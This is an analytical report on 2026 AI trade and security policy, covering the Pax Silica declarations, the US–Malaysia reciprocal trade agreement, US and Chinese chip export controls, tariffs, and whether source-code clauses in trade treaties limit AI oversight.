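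### The AI Opportunity Statement and the San Francisco Declaration

At the June summit, 35 countries signed a separate text, the AI Opportunity Statement. ITIF describes its aims as wider access to AI, faster development and deployment, and better digital infrastructure. Signatories also commit to pro-growth policies over strict rules on AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* quotes Helberg as saying that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".

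A country could sign the statement and still require hospitals to use only tested software, because a preference for growth does not rule out testing. But a company that objected to such a rule could quote the statement against it. The text that deals most directly with how governments should regulate AI therefore supports opponents of AI safety measures more than their advocates.

The two memberships overlap only partly. *Pax Silica’s Cookie-Crumb Investments Will Not Feed the Philippines* (Gabriela, 2026) counts 23 signatories of the Declaration among the 35, and 12 countries that had signed only the newer statement. Lithuania joined the AI Opportunity Statement in June (Kauno diena, *Lietuva prisijungė prie JAV iniciatyvos stiprinti bendradarbiavimą dirbtinio intelekto srityje*, 2026), but in September its foreign minister was still planning to join the Declaration (Daily Baltic, *Budrys*,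 2026).

A smaller group of ten governments went further on 15 November 2026 by signing the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The signatories are the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), they want to protect sensitive technology, including software, materials and manufacturing knowledge that a hostile actor could exploit, and critical infrastructure, such as ports, power networks and communications. They propose five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience.

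The San Francisco declaration is clearer about what trust means, since its signatories call themselves "aligned partners". The group on security and resilience could in principle take up model testing, but the published summary is about theft, disruption and hostile control. The declaration creates no treaty obligations or trade bans, as Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes. The Philippines, which has offered more land to Pax Silica than any other member, is not among the ten signatories.

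Pax Silica does plan to verify cargo. In June Helberg announced Pax Pass, which would give partners' AI hardware faster processing through Panama once shipments had been checked. In August the State Department invited bids for what seems to be the same project, with awards of up to US$50 million. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not confirm that anyone had won an award. It also found no record of how much the government had spent from the US$250 million Pax Silica Fund, which the department announced in March.

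### The American AI Exports Program

The "full stack" that signatories hope to receive resembles the packages offered under an earlier American program. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, directing the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, servers, cloud services, data systems, AI models, security measures and applications for a field such as health care, and they name the target countries. Officials choose priority packages, which can then receive government help such as loans, loan guarantees and diplomatic support.

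A package for Philippine hospitals might include American processors in a local data centre, an American company's cloud software and AI model, and a program for reading X-rays. The hospitals would get a system whose parts work together, perhaps on cheaper credit. They would also find it harder to replace any one part with a competitor's.

The order does not make Pax Silica membership a condition for receiving a package, so a neutral country such as Malaysia could get one and a signatory may not. The companies must still comply with US export controls, so a package does not replace an export licence. Partner status could matter informally, since officials have discretion over both packages and licences and may favour governments they regard as friendly. The order requires measures to secure the models against theft and attack, but it does not require evidence that a medical model gives correct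 diagnoses. The programme could therefore help finance the untested American model in the third case.

An early test in June 2026 showed that partner status did not guarantee access to American AI models. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic, an American AI developer, to disable access to its latest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, The National reports. The department feared that the models could be compromised and fall into the wrong hands. The order made no exception for partners, so it covered users in Japan, a founding signatory. Washington gave no warning and later reversed the decision, according to Simanjuntak. India asked for assurances that it would not happen again, and European leaders cited the episode as a reason to depend less on American models. The EU still signed the Declaration that month.

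### The Philippine industrial zone

The most concrete project under Pax Silica is a planned 4,000-acre industrial zone (about 16 square kilometres) in New Clark City, north of Manila. The US and Philippine governments announced it on 16 April 2026, when the Philippines joined Pax Silica, and described it as the initiative's first "AI-native" industrial hub. It would host chip-related manufacturing, data centres and research.

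Officials have promised large benefits from the zone. Estimates presented at a Philippine Senate hearing in August included 200,000 direct jobs, US$70 billion of investment over ten years and transfers of semiconductor technology, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*. Even if the whole US$250 million Pax Silica Fund went to the zone, it would cover less than 0.5 per cent of that investment. Companies and other investors would have to provide nearly all of the money, and a political declaration cannot oblige them to do so.

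The governments announced the project before settling its terms. In May they were still negotiating which industries the zone would host and who would govern it (Balaoing-Pelkmans, 2026, *Pax Silica and the Philippine Industrial Upgrading Challenge*). Philippine officials publicly rejected proposals to put the zone under US jurisdiction or give it immunity like an embassy's. In November President Marcos and the US ambassador confirmed that there would be no Pax Silica signing during Trump's visit to Manila (The Star, 2026, *No Pax Silica signing during Trump's Manila visit*). The Philippines had already signed the Declaration, so the unsigned document was presumably a more detailed agreement. There is no public evidence that construction has begun.

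Opposition has grown faster than the zone. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that more than 70 organisations have formed a Network Opposed to Pax Silica and that tens of thousands of people have protested. Opponents fear that the project will displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people and strain water and electricity supplies. Government estimates put its water use at up to 90 million litres a day, enough for the homes of 600,000 people at 150 litres per person.

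### Investment, coercion and dependence

Supporters of joining Pax Silica argue that it reduces exposure to coercion. The Australian Institute of International Affairs notes that China has used its dominance of rare-earth refining to pressure Japan and the United States, so a second source would weaken the threat. Helberg made the same point at India's signing, and Lokmat Times quoted him in its headline, *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026).

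Critics reply that members exchange one dependence for another, and they can cite the June cut-off as a good example. Whether they are right depends on whether a member can keep its existing suppliers. A country that adds American suppliers to its Chinese ones can turn to either if the other fails, but a country that has to drop the Chinese ones is as exposed as before, only to a different government. The Declaration's call to reduce "excessive" dependencies would allow members to keep both, but pressure from Washington may push them towards dropping Chinese suppliers. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the signatories an "exclusive small circle" and argues that excluding China will raise costs. China has an obvious interest in that conclusion and the article gives no figures,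 but having fewer suppliers does usually mean higher prices.

For the Philippines, the dispute is mostly about what kind of work the zone would bring. Gabriela points out that the country has assembled and tested chips for foreign companies for over 50 years without industrialising, and that foreign investments of 42.6 billion pesos in early 2026 were expected to create only 13,108 jobs. The official forecasts for the zone imply US$350,000 of investment per job, around six times as much as in Gabriela's example. This is plausible for chip plants and data centres, which need expensive machines and relatively few workers, but it makes the zone a poor way to create jobs unless the jobs are unusually good.

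Balaoing-Pelkmans shares the worry that the zone could become an enclave that foreign companies design, own and run. But local firms are moving into engineering services, equipment design and cybersecurity, according to consultations with Philippine industry. On this view, the benefit will depend less on the amount of investment than on training, local suppliers and government programmes that survive a change of administration.

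The Lowy Institute argues that the Philippines should respond to the risk of low-value work by negotiating hard over technology transfer and training, because staying out would mean falling behind its neighbours. It adds that the opportunity may not last. American defence contractors are already choosing mineral suppliers that will satisfy rules due to apply fully in about five years, and the Philippines has fewer ties to Chinese capital than most of its neighbours.

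The argument about timing is persuasive for minerals, but the case for bargaining is weaker than it looks. The article's example of successful upgrading is Indonesia, which raised its nickel-related exports from about US$6 billion in 2013 to nearly US$30 billion in 2022 by banning exports of raw nickel. Partners who want secure access to minerals are unlikely to welcome that tactic. The Philippines also offered its land when it signed, before it had secured terms. It can still withhold the final agreement, and its refusal to give up jurisdiction suggests it is willing to use that leverage.

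### Why most of ASEAN has stayed out

Singapore and the Philippines are the only Southeast Asian signatories, and their reasons differ. In a 2026 survey that Simanjuntak cites, 76.8 per cent of Philippine respondents would side with the United States over China if forced to choose. The Philippines has a territorial dispute with China in the South China Sea, and a zone that mattered to American industry would give the United States another reason to keep nearby sea routes open. The zone might also make the Philippines a more attractive target in a conflict.

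In Singapore, 66.3 per cent of respondents chose China, up from 47.1 per cent a year earlier. Simanjuntak explains the government's signing of the Declaration as an easy way to balance close trade with China against a long military relationship with the United States. The Declaration suits that purpose because it requires little of Singapore. The San Francisco Declaration, which refers to "aligned partners", may be harder to present to Beijing as routine economic cooperation.

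Other members are warier of visible alignment. Malaysia is determined to avoid taking sides, according to The Star's *Pax Silica* (2026). Staying out does not exempt its data centres from US export controls, and the region may face tighter limits on the export and use of advanced chips, according to The Star's *Post-Jensen Huang US chip curbs threaten South-East Asia’s AI boom* (2026). A government may therefore have to stop companies from diverting restricted chips to China whether or not it has signed an agreement.

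ASEAN could negotiate with the United States as a group. Simanjuntak suggests it could ask for investment in local mineral processing, technology transfer and advance notice before Washington restricts access to frontier models. The request for notice seems the most achievable because it would not stop the United States from acting, and it would still give a hospital time to find another system. But Simanjuntak doubts that members will stay united, since the Philippines and Indonesia, which have the most minerals to bargain with, also have the most to gain from separate deals.

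Malaysia and Cambodia signed Agreements on Reciprocal Trade with the United States in October 2025, and Indonesia signed one in February 2026. The three countries gained terms on trade and minerals without joining Pax Silica, but the agreements contain their own security commitments.

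## Market access in exchange for security alignment

President Trump and Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, signed the US–Malaysia Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART) in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. Malaysia agreed to cut duties on many American goods and to follow the United States on export controls and some trade restrictions against other countries. In return, the United States set its "reciprocal" tariff on Malaysian goods at 19 per cent, down from the original 24 per cent, and exempted some products. The US Supreme Court struck down that tariff four months later, but Malaysia now cites the agreement in its defence against new US tariffs.

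### What Malaysia promised

The security commitments fall mostly on Malaysia. The section on economic and national security in The American Presidency Project's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) uses "Malaysia shall" nine times and "the United States shall" once, in a promise to streamline defence trade. But most of Malaysia's duties include a qualifying phrase. In its *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA’s Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, relies on these phrases to argue that the country remains free to make its own decisions.

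Article 5.1 concerns US restrictions on imports from third countries. For example, the United States might put a 50 per cent tariff on Chinese electrical equipment for data centres because it considered this relevant to its national security. It would then notify Malaysia, which "shall adopt or maintain a measure with equivalent restrictive effect" or agree on a timeline for doing so. Malaysia could comply without copying the tariff, for instance by setting a quota that kept out as much Chinese equipment.

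MITI says Malaysia must act only if it shares the concern, and only after discussions. The text partly supports this. Malaysia's measure is "to address a shared economic or national security concern", which could be a condition or just a description of the measure's purpose. If it is a condition, the article does not specify who decides whether Malaysia shares the concern. The article also requires notification, not discussions. Malaysia's best protection is that the timeline must be "acceptable to both Parties". It could use this to delay a measure by holding out for a slow timeline, but not to refuse the measure.

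Matching a US tariff could also breach Malaysia's commitments to other countries. As a member of the Information Technology Agreement, Malaysia cannot charge tariffs on computers and many other products from any WTO member, including China. The ART cannot release it from that commitment. To match a US tariff on Chinese servers, Malaysia would have to show that a security exception applied.

Under Article 5.2, on export controls, Malaysia is to act "through its domestic regulatory process" to cooperate with the United States on sensitive trade under the existing multilateral regimes, "align with all unilateral export controls" that the United States has "in force", and stop its own companies from doing anything to "backfill or undermine" them. Backfilling means selling customers what American companies may not sell them. The wording could require Malaysia to do all three things, or only to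 cooperate towards them. On the scale of legal force used for AI clauses, the first reading creates a firm duty without a tribunal and the second a duty to take part in joint work.

MITI takes the softer reading, and its answer leaves out the words about alignment and backfilling. USTR's summary, *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, partly supports MITI's reading, since it too describes the commitment as "cooperating on export controls". The reference to a domestic process lets Malaysia choose which of its laws to use, such as its Strategic Trade Act 2010, but is harder to read as letting Malaysia choose whether to align.

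Read strictly, the word "all" in Article 5.2 could also oblige Malaysia to support controls that restrict its own citizens. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department cut off access to two Anthropic models for foreigners, including Malaysians. If that order counted as an export control, a strict reading would have required Malaysia to support it, and perhaps to stop a local company from offering Malaysians a substitute. It is also unclear whether "in force" covers only the controls that existed at signing or also any that the US adopts later.

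Malaysia's duty regarding blacklisted firms is weaker. It must cooperate, in a manner consistent with its domestic law, "with a view to restricting" its nationals' dealings with people and firms under Treasury sanctions and with companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List, to which exporters may not send controlled American goods without a licence. MITI is right that Article 5.1 does not require Malaysia to follow US sanctions, but Article 5.2 covers the sanctions lists, and MITI's answer on that article does not mention them.

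Articles 3.3 and 5.3 deal with Malaysia's other trade agreements. Under Article 3.3, Malaysia must consult the United States before entering into a digital trade agreement "that jeopardizes essential U.S. interests". As MITI says, this does not give the United States a veto. If the ART had been in force when Malaysia signed ASEAN's DEFA, the United States could have asked for talks but could not have blocked the signature.

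If consultations fail, Article 5.3 lets the United States terminate the ART and restore the 24 per cent tariff when Malaysia enters a new "bilateral free trade agreement or preferential economic agreement" with a country that threatens essential US interests. ASEAN states signed their upgraded trade agreement with China two days after the ART. Malaysia could argue that this pact is not bilateral, and the United States could reply that "bilateral" describes only the free trade agreement. The argument matters less now because the Supreme Court struck down the tariff that the clause would restore.

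Article 7.4 lets a government that considers the other in breach act under its own law, after giving notice and seeking consultations "when practicable", but creates no tribunal. The agreement also does not prevent either side from imposing additional tariffs to remedy unfair trade practices or protect its economic or national security. Both governments have these rights, but the United States is Malaysia's largest export market, worth RM198.65 billion in 2024, so an American tariff would do far more damage than a Malaysian one. Either government can leave the agreement on 180 days' notice under Article 7.5.

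On balance, the qualifying phrases give Malaysia more say over how and when it aligns than over whether it does. Malaysia can refuse mainly because it has the right to leave the agreement and has not yet ratified it.

### The terms for Cambodia and Indonesia

These deals repeatedly include commitments to mirror US actions against third countries and to screen foreign investment, according to Manak. Indonesia's agreement includes provisions on export controls and on suppliers of communications technology. Indonesia normally reserves shipping in its waters for Indonesian-flagged vessels, but the agreement, unusually, lets foreign ships install undersea telecommunication cables unless they are associated with a "country of concern". The exemption should make it easier to connect Indonesian data centres, but it also makes foreign ships' eligibility for the work depend on political alignment.

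Indonesia also accepted closer supervision. Its officials must meet the US Trade Representative every two weeks while it reforms its pre-shipment inspections. Its investment commitment is weaker than Malaysia's. Indonesia will "endeavor to facilitate" at least US$10 billion of investment in the United States, while Malaysia "shall facilitate, to the extent practicable", about US$70 billion over ten years. However, Indonesia committed to buying US$33 billion of American aircraft, farm goods and energy.

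MITI concedes that Cambodia received better treatment in some respects because it is one of the least developed countries, but adds that Malaysia did not have to eliminate its import duties on all American goods. This comparison covers only commercial terms, so it is not evidence that Cambodia's security obligations are lighter. Cambodia has a much smaller data-centre industry than Malaysia, so aligning with controls on AI chips would probably be less of a burden.

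### US chip controls and Malaysia's permits

The US Commerce Department requires a licence to send certain goods to certain countries, companies or users. Since October 2022 these goods have included advanced AI processors and servers that contain them. The rules still apply after the goods leave the United States, so a Malaysian company that resells such a processor to a buyer in China may need an American licence.

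The controls have changed often, and so has what "alignment" requires. Under the October 2023 version, shipments to Malaysia generally did not need a licence, but shipments to a data centre there did if the data centre's parent company was headquartered in China. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have extended licensing to most of the world and limited how many processors countries such as Malaysia could import. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, days before companies had to comply. In January 2026 the Commerce Department softened its policy on China itself, agreeing to consider sales of some processors, including Nvidia's H200, case by case.

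Malaysia introduced its own permit rule on 14 July 2025, three months before it signed the ART. Anyone who exports high-performance American AI chips from Malaysia, or moves them through the country, needs a permit under the Strategic Trade Act. Companies must also give the authorities at least 30 days' notice before shipping an item that is not on Malaysia's control list if they know or suspect that someone will misuse it. The permit rule does not limit what a company may do with chips that stay in Malaysia.

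### What alignment means for a data centre in Johor

Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, has the country's largest cluster of data centres. A Malaysian-owned company there could rent 10,000 American processors to a local bank, a Japanese carmaker and a Chinese AI developer.

The company can buy more processors only if American law allows it. To sell old servers to a buyer in Thailand, it needs a Malaysian permit and must also check the American rules on resale. If the servers' power and cooling equipment comes from China, a matching measure under Article 5.1 could raise the price of that equipment.

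The Chinese customer is the difficult case because it uses the processors remotely and never takes possession of them. American controls have focused more on where chips go than on who rents them, so the rental could be lawful even if the customer could not buy the same processors for a data centre in Shanghai. If the customer is on the Entity List, Article 5.2 would commit Malaysia to working towards restrictions on the deal. If the customer is not listed, US officials could still argue that the rental undermines their controls, and Malaysia could reply that it does not, because the controls do not forbid it.

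If the United States decides that Malaysia is cooperating on security, it "may take such cooperation into account" when it administers its export controls. Alignment therefore would not guarantee the company any processors. A licence or a promised quota would be much more useful to a company spending billions on buildings and power lines.

Alignment also would not make the company's AI safer in most respects. Its obligations would depend on who the customer is and where the chips go, not on what the customer's model does. The Japanese carmaker could train a dangerously unreliable driving system on the same machines without raising any issue under Article 5.2. The controls might still prevent some serious harm if limiting access to computing power kept a hostile military from training a more capable system, but they would not involve testing any system.

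### China's proposed controls

Companies in Johor may soon face a second set of export controls. On 16 October 2026 China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not accessing them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers, and future open-source exports would get simplified licensing. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that preventing misuse was one of its aims. Until the ministry issues a final list, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of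 Chinese AI* (2026).

Under the draft, the Chinese developer would need Chinese approval to install a restricted model on the Johor machines. It could avoid that requirement by keeping the model in China and serving Malaysian customers over the internet, but the Johor company would then lose the business. A Malaysian hospital that downloads a model whose weights are already public should notice no difference.

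A company can obey both the American and Chinese regimes by turning customers away, but it faces a worse problem if one government punishes it for complying with the other's rules. China's 2021 law against foreign sanctions allows countermeasures against organisations that help carry out foreign measures China considers discriminatory. A Malaysian company that dropped a Chinese customer because of the Entity List might therefore have to justify that decision to Beijing, and the ART offers it no help with that.

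### From emergency tariffs to Section 301

The Supreme Court's ruling of 20 February 2026 removed the 19 per cent tariff along with the other emergency tariffs. A temporary surcharge of 10 per cent replaced them and, as Manak explains, could last only 150 days unless Congress extended it. Malaysia's exporters therefore faced a lower rate than their government had negotiated.

In mid-March Johari Abdul Ghani, Malaysia's trade minister, said the agreement was "no longer there, it's null and void", according to The Star's *ART is ‘null and void’, Johari confirms after Supreme Court ruling* (2026). The Statesman's *A deal under doubt* reports that hours later the ministry said he had "misspoken". After a Cabinet meeting on 17 March, the government told reporters only that talks with Washington would continue, according to Malay Mail (2026).

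Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States* argues that the ruling removed the legal basis for the whole agreement. This is persuasive about the American side of the bargain, a reduction in a tariff that no longer exists. But a ruling on one country's domestic law does not cancel a treaty text, and the security articles do not depend on the emergency-powers statute. The agreement was not void, but it had not entered into force. Under Article 7.2, it takes effect 60 days after the governments notify each other that they have completed their legal procedures, unless they agree on another date. In July Johari said that the government would consult MPs before deciding whether to ratify, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026). Five opposition MPs had already sued over the agreement, and The Star's *Anwar, govt apply to strike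 out MPs' suit over US tariff deal* (2026) reports that the government applied to have the case dismissed.

The United States was meanwhile rebuilding its tariffs under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. This law lets the US Trade Representative (USTR) investigate a country's trade practices and impose tariffs if it finds that those practices are unreasonable and harm American commerce. Unlike the temporary surcharge, these tariffs can differ by country. On 11 March, USTR (2026) opened investigations into excess manufacturing capacity in 16 economies. These included Malaysia, Cambodia and Indonesia, which had already signed deals.

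A separate investigation into forced labour produced results first. On 24 July, as the surcharge was due to expire, the United States imposed a 10 per cent tariff on Malaysian goods. *Why Malaysia's 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived* (Yusof, 2026) reports that the rate was lower than those of Malaysia's regional rivals but depended on promised labour reforms. Malaysia has two years to meet its commitments, according to Malaysiakini's *Forced labour* (2026). The ART's labour article sets a similar deadline of two years from entry into force for banning imports made with forced labour. Malaysia thus seems to be receiving a lower tariff in return for promises in an agreement it has not ratified.

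On 25 November USTR (2026) concluded that the practices of 14 economies were "unreasonable" and burdened US commerce. It proposed a tariff of up to 18 per cent on Malaysian goods, or up to 25 per cent if it finds Malaysia's commitments under the ART unsatisfactory, according to Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026). The tariff would not take effect until after a public hearing on 25 January, and Malaysia expects the final rate in the first quarter of 2027.

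Johari says the ART caps total tariffs on Malaysian goods at 19 per cent. In Free Malaysia Today's *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%, says Johari* (2026), the minister fears that the proposed 18 per cent will be added to the existing 10 per cent. But Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026) reports that USTR took the existing duties into account and would not simply add the new rate to them. An American importer of US$1,000 worth of Malaysian rubber gloves would pay US$280 in these tariffs if the rates are added together and US$180 if the 18 per cent is the total.

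The legal argument for the 19 per cent ceiling is weak. The agreement is not in force, its tariff article provides only for a revised "reciprocal" rate, and Article 7.4 permits additional tariffs against unfair trade practices, which is how the United States describes the new ones. The political argument is stronger. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said that the proposed ceilings follow the deals of the past year and that "we're sticking to that", according to The Korea Times' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026). An 18 per cent total would be one percentage point below Malaysia's ceiling.

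### Where the ASEAN deals stand

| Country | Status of its reciprocal trade deal | Proposed ceiling, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Signed October 2025; ratification undecided in July 2026 | 18%, or up to 25% if USTR is dissatisfied |
| Cambodia | Signed October 2025; entry into force unconfirmed | 18% |
| Indonesia | Signed February 2026; entry into force unconfirmed | 18% |
| Thailand | Talks substantially concluded; no confirmed signature | 18% |
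| Vietnam | No final agreement | 35%, or 20% with a deal |
| Singapore | No reciprocal trade agreement | 20%, or 10% with a deal |

The description of Thailand's talks comes from the American law firm behind Thompson Hine SmarTrade. The Korea Times reports a 10 per cent ceiling for Singapore but does not mention the condition that Newsroom America attaches to it. Singapore is on the list even though it has had a free trade agreement with the United States, approved by Congress, since 2004. The Philippines is not among the 14 economies.

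### Does tariff pressure buy durable alignment?

Supporters of these deals could argue that a country that depends on the American market will align its security policy with Washington to keep its access, and that the alignment will last as long as the threat of tariffs remains credible. The Supreme Court weakened that threat in February, but the administration had replacement tariffs ready within days and more selective ones by July. Section 301 requires investigations and hearings, so a president can't use it as quickly as the emergency tariffs, but it has survived so far. A partner that expected the tariffs to disappear would have been wrong. Domestic politics could still weaken the threat, since 62 per cent of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by The Korea Times supported efforts to repeal the tariffs.

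Alignment must also bring a reward that a country would lose by refusing, and the evidence that it does is mixed. Malaysia, Cambodia and Indonesia signed agreements but face the same 18 per cent ceiling as Thailand. Vietnam, however, would face tariffs 15 percentage points lower if it concluded a deal, and Malaysia's could rise by seven points if it disappointed USTR. That increase would add at most about RM10 billion a year in duties, based on the roughly RM142 billion of Malaysia's 2024 exports to the United States that were not semiconductors. Semiconductors, worth RM56.2 billion, fall under a different tariff law, and other products may also be exempt. American importers would pay the duties, but Malaysian exporters would probably have to cut their prices or lose orders.

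The reward is less attractive because the United States can change it at will. Malaysia negotiated a rate of 19 per cent, paid 10 per cent after the ruling, and may soon pay 18, 25 or 28. MITI argued in 2025 that the agreement would give exporters a "clearer, certain and predictable environment". That prediction has not held up, although MITI may still be right that Malaysia would be worse off without a deal, given what Vietnam faces. Tariffs on cooperative countries can also undermine their own purpose. Gundermann argues in *USTR's Overcapacity Findings* (2026) that the November proposals will hurt American efforts to deal with global excess capacity.

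Whether the promise changes what the partner does also matters. *Sovereignty and due process placed at the forefront* (The Vibes, 2025) reports that MITI stressed in November 2025 that the agreement had required no amendments to Malaysian law. If so, either existing laws already allowed Malaysia to do what the United States wanted, or much of the alignment has yet to happen. The clearest example of alignment, Malaysia's permit rule for AI chips, came before the agreement. Malaysia introduced it during the tariff negotiations, a week after Trump threatened the country with a 25 per cent rate. But US officials were also considering limits on chip shipments to Malaysia at the time, which bear more directly on a rule about chips. The forced-labour commitments are better evidence for tariff pressure, because USTR tied a specific tariff to them.

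Durability is the weakest part of the argument. A year after signing, Malaysia had neither ratified nor abandoned the agreement. Its trade with the United States still rose by 10.1 per cent in the first four months of 2026, according to The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026), so the delay did not appear to hurt trade. When the new tariffs appeared, Malaysia invoked the ART's tariff ceiling but not its security articles. Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia to seek 19% US tariff ceiling in talks until March 2027* (2026) reports that Johari restated that position at an event for the Malaysian assembly plant of BYD, a Chinese carmaker. Such Chinese investment is lawful and probably good for Malaysia, but it suggests that the government wants access to both markets and will align only as far as it must.

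The data centres in Johor may give Malaysia a stronger incentive to follow the American chip rules than any tariff does. If a few operators passed processors to blacklisted buyers, Washington could restrict supplies to the whole country, so Malaysia has its own reason to enforce the permit rule. That reason does not depend on the ART or on what an American court decides about tariffs. It would weaken if Chinese companies began to export processors good enough to replace the American ones.

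## Whether source-code and data rules limit AI oversight

Article 3.4 of Malaysia's agreement with the United States also restricts when a Malaysian inspector may demand an American AI company's source code, the instructions that programmers write for a computer in languages such as Python. Many trade agreements contain a similar clause, which typically stops a government from making a foreign company hand over or reveal its code as a condition of selling software in the country. Critics say these clauses will keep regulators from examining AI systems properly. They are right about some demands and some treaties, but the wording varies, and source code is often not what an examiner most needs to see.

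### Why companies want the clauses

A company may spend years writing a program that a competitor could copy in an afternoon. Copyright protects the written code but not the ideas behind it, and patents expire. Developers therefore rely mainly on secrecy, according to Mahusin and Prilliadi's *Shaping Source Code Provision in DEFA* (2025), a brief from ERIA, a research institute for ASEAN and East Asia. A court cannot restore that secrecy if an official passes the code to a local rival.

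*Algorithms Off-limits?* (Irion, 2022) traces the clauses to disputes over forced technology transfer, in which a government admits a foreign company only if the company discloses valuable knowledge. Technology exporters such as the United States and the European Union have accused China and others of this.

It is less clear that the clauses solve the problem. Jones, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy* that the governments that force disclosure have not signed treaties containing such clauses. Companies also can't normally bring a complaint under a clause of this kind, because it is a promise between states, whereas they can sue under domestic trade-secret law. Irion notes that the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States put the clause in agreements with one another, although nobody accuses them of forcing disclosure.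 They aim to establish standard wording for later talks with other countries. This is a reasonable tactic, but it restricts their own regulators now in return for protection they may never get.

### From the Trans-Pacific Partnership to the US–Malaysia deal

The Trans-Pacific Partnership of 2016 contained an early version of the source-code clause. The United States withdrew, but the other eleven countries kept the clause in the CPTPP of 2018. It covers "mass-market software" and excludes software for critical infrastructure. A government may require a company to change its code to comply with the law, but the clause gives officials no right to read the code, so it is hard for them to know what change to require.

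The US–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), also from 2018, dropped the limit to mass-market software and extended protection to any "algorithm expressed in that source code". It defines an algorithm broadly enough to include almost any fixed procedure for solving a problem. The USMCA also lets regulators and courts demand code for a specific investigation or case. Mercurio and Yu's *An AI Policy for the (Near) Future* describes it as the first agreement to protect algorithms explicitly. They think the addition matters because an algorithm can take forms other than code. Irion doubts that it changes much, since an algorithm written as code is already source code. US–Japan and UK–Japan agreements adopted similar wording.

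In 2019 American officials proposed a source-code clause at the WTO that covered even descriptions of algorithms, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trade Pacts Should Not Have Special Secrecy Guarantees*. In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for source-code clauses there, along with its proposals on data flows and server locations, because it wanted more freedom to regulate AI. New Zealand also stopped negotiating such clauses after its Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the government, found that the CPTPP's clause did not adequately address concerns about biased algorithms. The WTO's draft agreement on electronic commerce now contains no binding source-code rule.

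Other governments continued to include source-code clauses in their agreements. IMDA, Singapore's digital regulator, says in its summary of Singapore's agreement with South Korea that the clause lets developers "trust the market". The EU's 2025 agreement with South Korea also covers source code. The second Trump administration then revived the American version of the clause in its October 2025 agreement with Malaysia.

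| Agreement | What a government may not demand | What a regulator may still demand |
|---|---|---|
| CPTPP (2018) | Source code of mass-market software | Changes to the code, with no stated right to read it |
| USMCA (2018) | Source code and algorithms expressed in it | Both, for a specific investigation or case |
| UK–Ukraine (2023) | Source code and algorithms embedded in it | Source code, for inspections and investigations, including by designated testing bodies |
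| EU–Singapore (2025) | Source code | Source code, before or after release |
| US–Malaysia (2025) | Particular technologies, production processes, source code and other proprietary knowledge | Source code and algorithms expressed in it, for a specific investigation or case |

### The critics' argument

The case against the clauses has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To oversee some AI systems properly, a regulator must look inside them.
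2. A source-code clause forbids a government to demand that access.
3. The exceptions are too narrow to restore it.
4. Oversight therefore suffers.

Dorobantu, Ostmann and Hitrova of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, set out an early version of the argument against the clause in a primer for trade negotiators, published in the 2021 collection *Addressing Impediments to Digital Trade*. In a passage Irion quotes, they accept that the clause reassures foreign developers but warn that it limits governments' powers to examine code "even when accompanied by extensive exemptions". Irion developed this argument more fully. Irion's article received US$5,000 through Public Citizen, an American campaign group, and drew on a study for German consumer organisations, so it and industry's submissions come from opposite sides of the debate.

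Jones and colleagues make the most detailed case that auditors need to look inside AI models. Auditors may want a model's weights and internal signals, as well as its training data, documentation and the results of the company's own tests. More access allows a more thorough audit, although Jones and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how much access a good audit of a large model requires. Irion illustrates what code can reveal with the Volkswagen case, in which academics found the lines of code used to cheat on diesel emissions tests.

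Unlike engine software, a language model behaves as it does mostly because of its weights, and the code that runs it may closely resemble code that anyone can download. Access to a model's internals is valuable, but the most valuable part often isn't source code.

The treaties that Irion examines do not define source code, so how much their clauses forbid depends on how the term is read. Jones and colleagues think it could reasonably extend to training data. That reading seems too broad, since an X-ray image in a training set does not instruct a computer to do anything. The UK–Ukraine agreement makes clear that its protection of source code does not extend to an algorithm expressed in another form, such as prose, so a regulator could still ask for a written explanation.

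Critics also worry about application programming interfaces (APIs), the parts of a program through which other software sends it queries and receives answers. In an earlier study, Irion argued that the clause would protect APIs, which auditors need, because programmers write them in source code. But a customer who queries a model through an API never sees the code behind it. The argument applies better to laws that would make companies redesign their APIs or publish how they work. Jones and colleagues recommend that treaties explicitly exclude APIs, which would remove the doubt and have few drawbacks.

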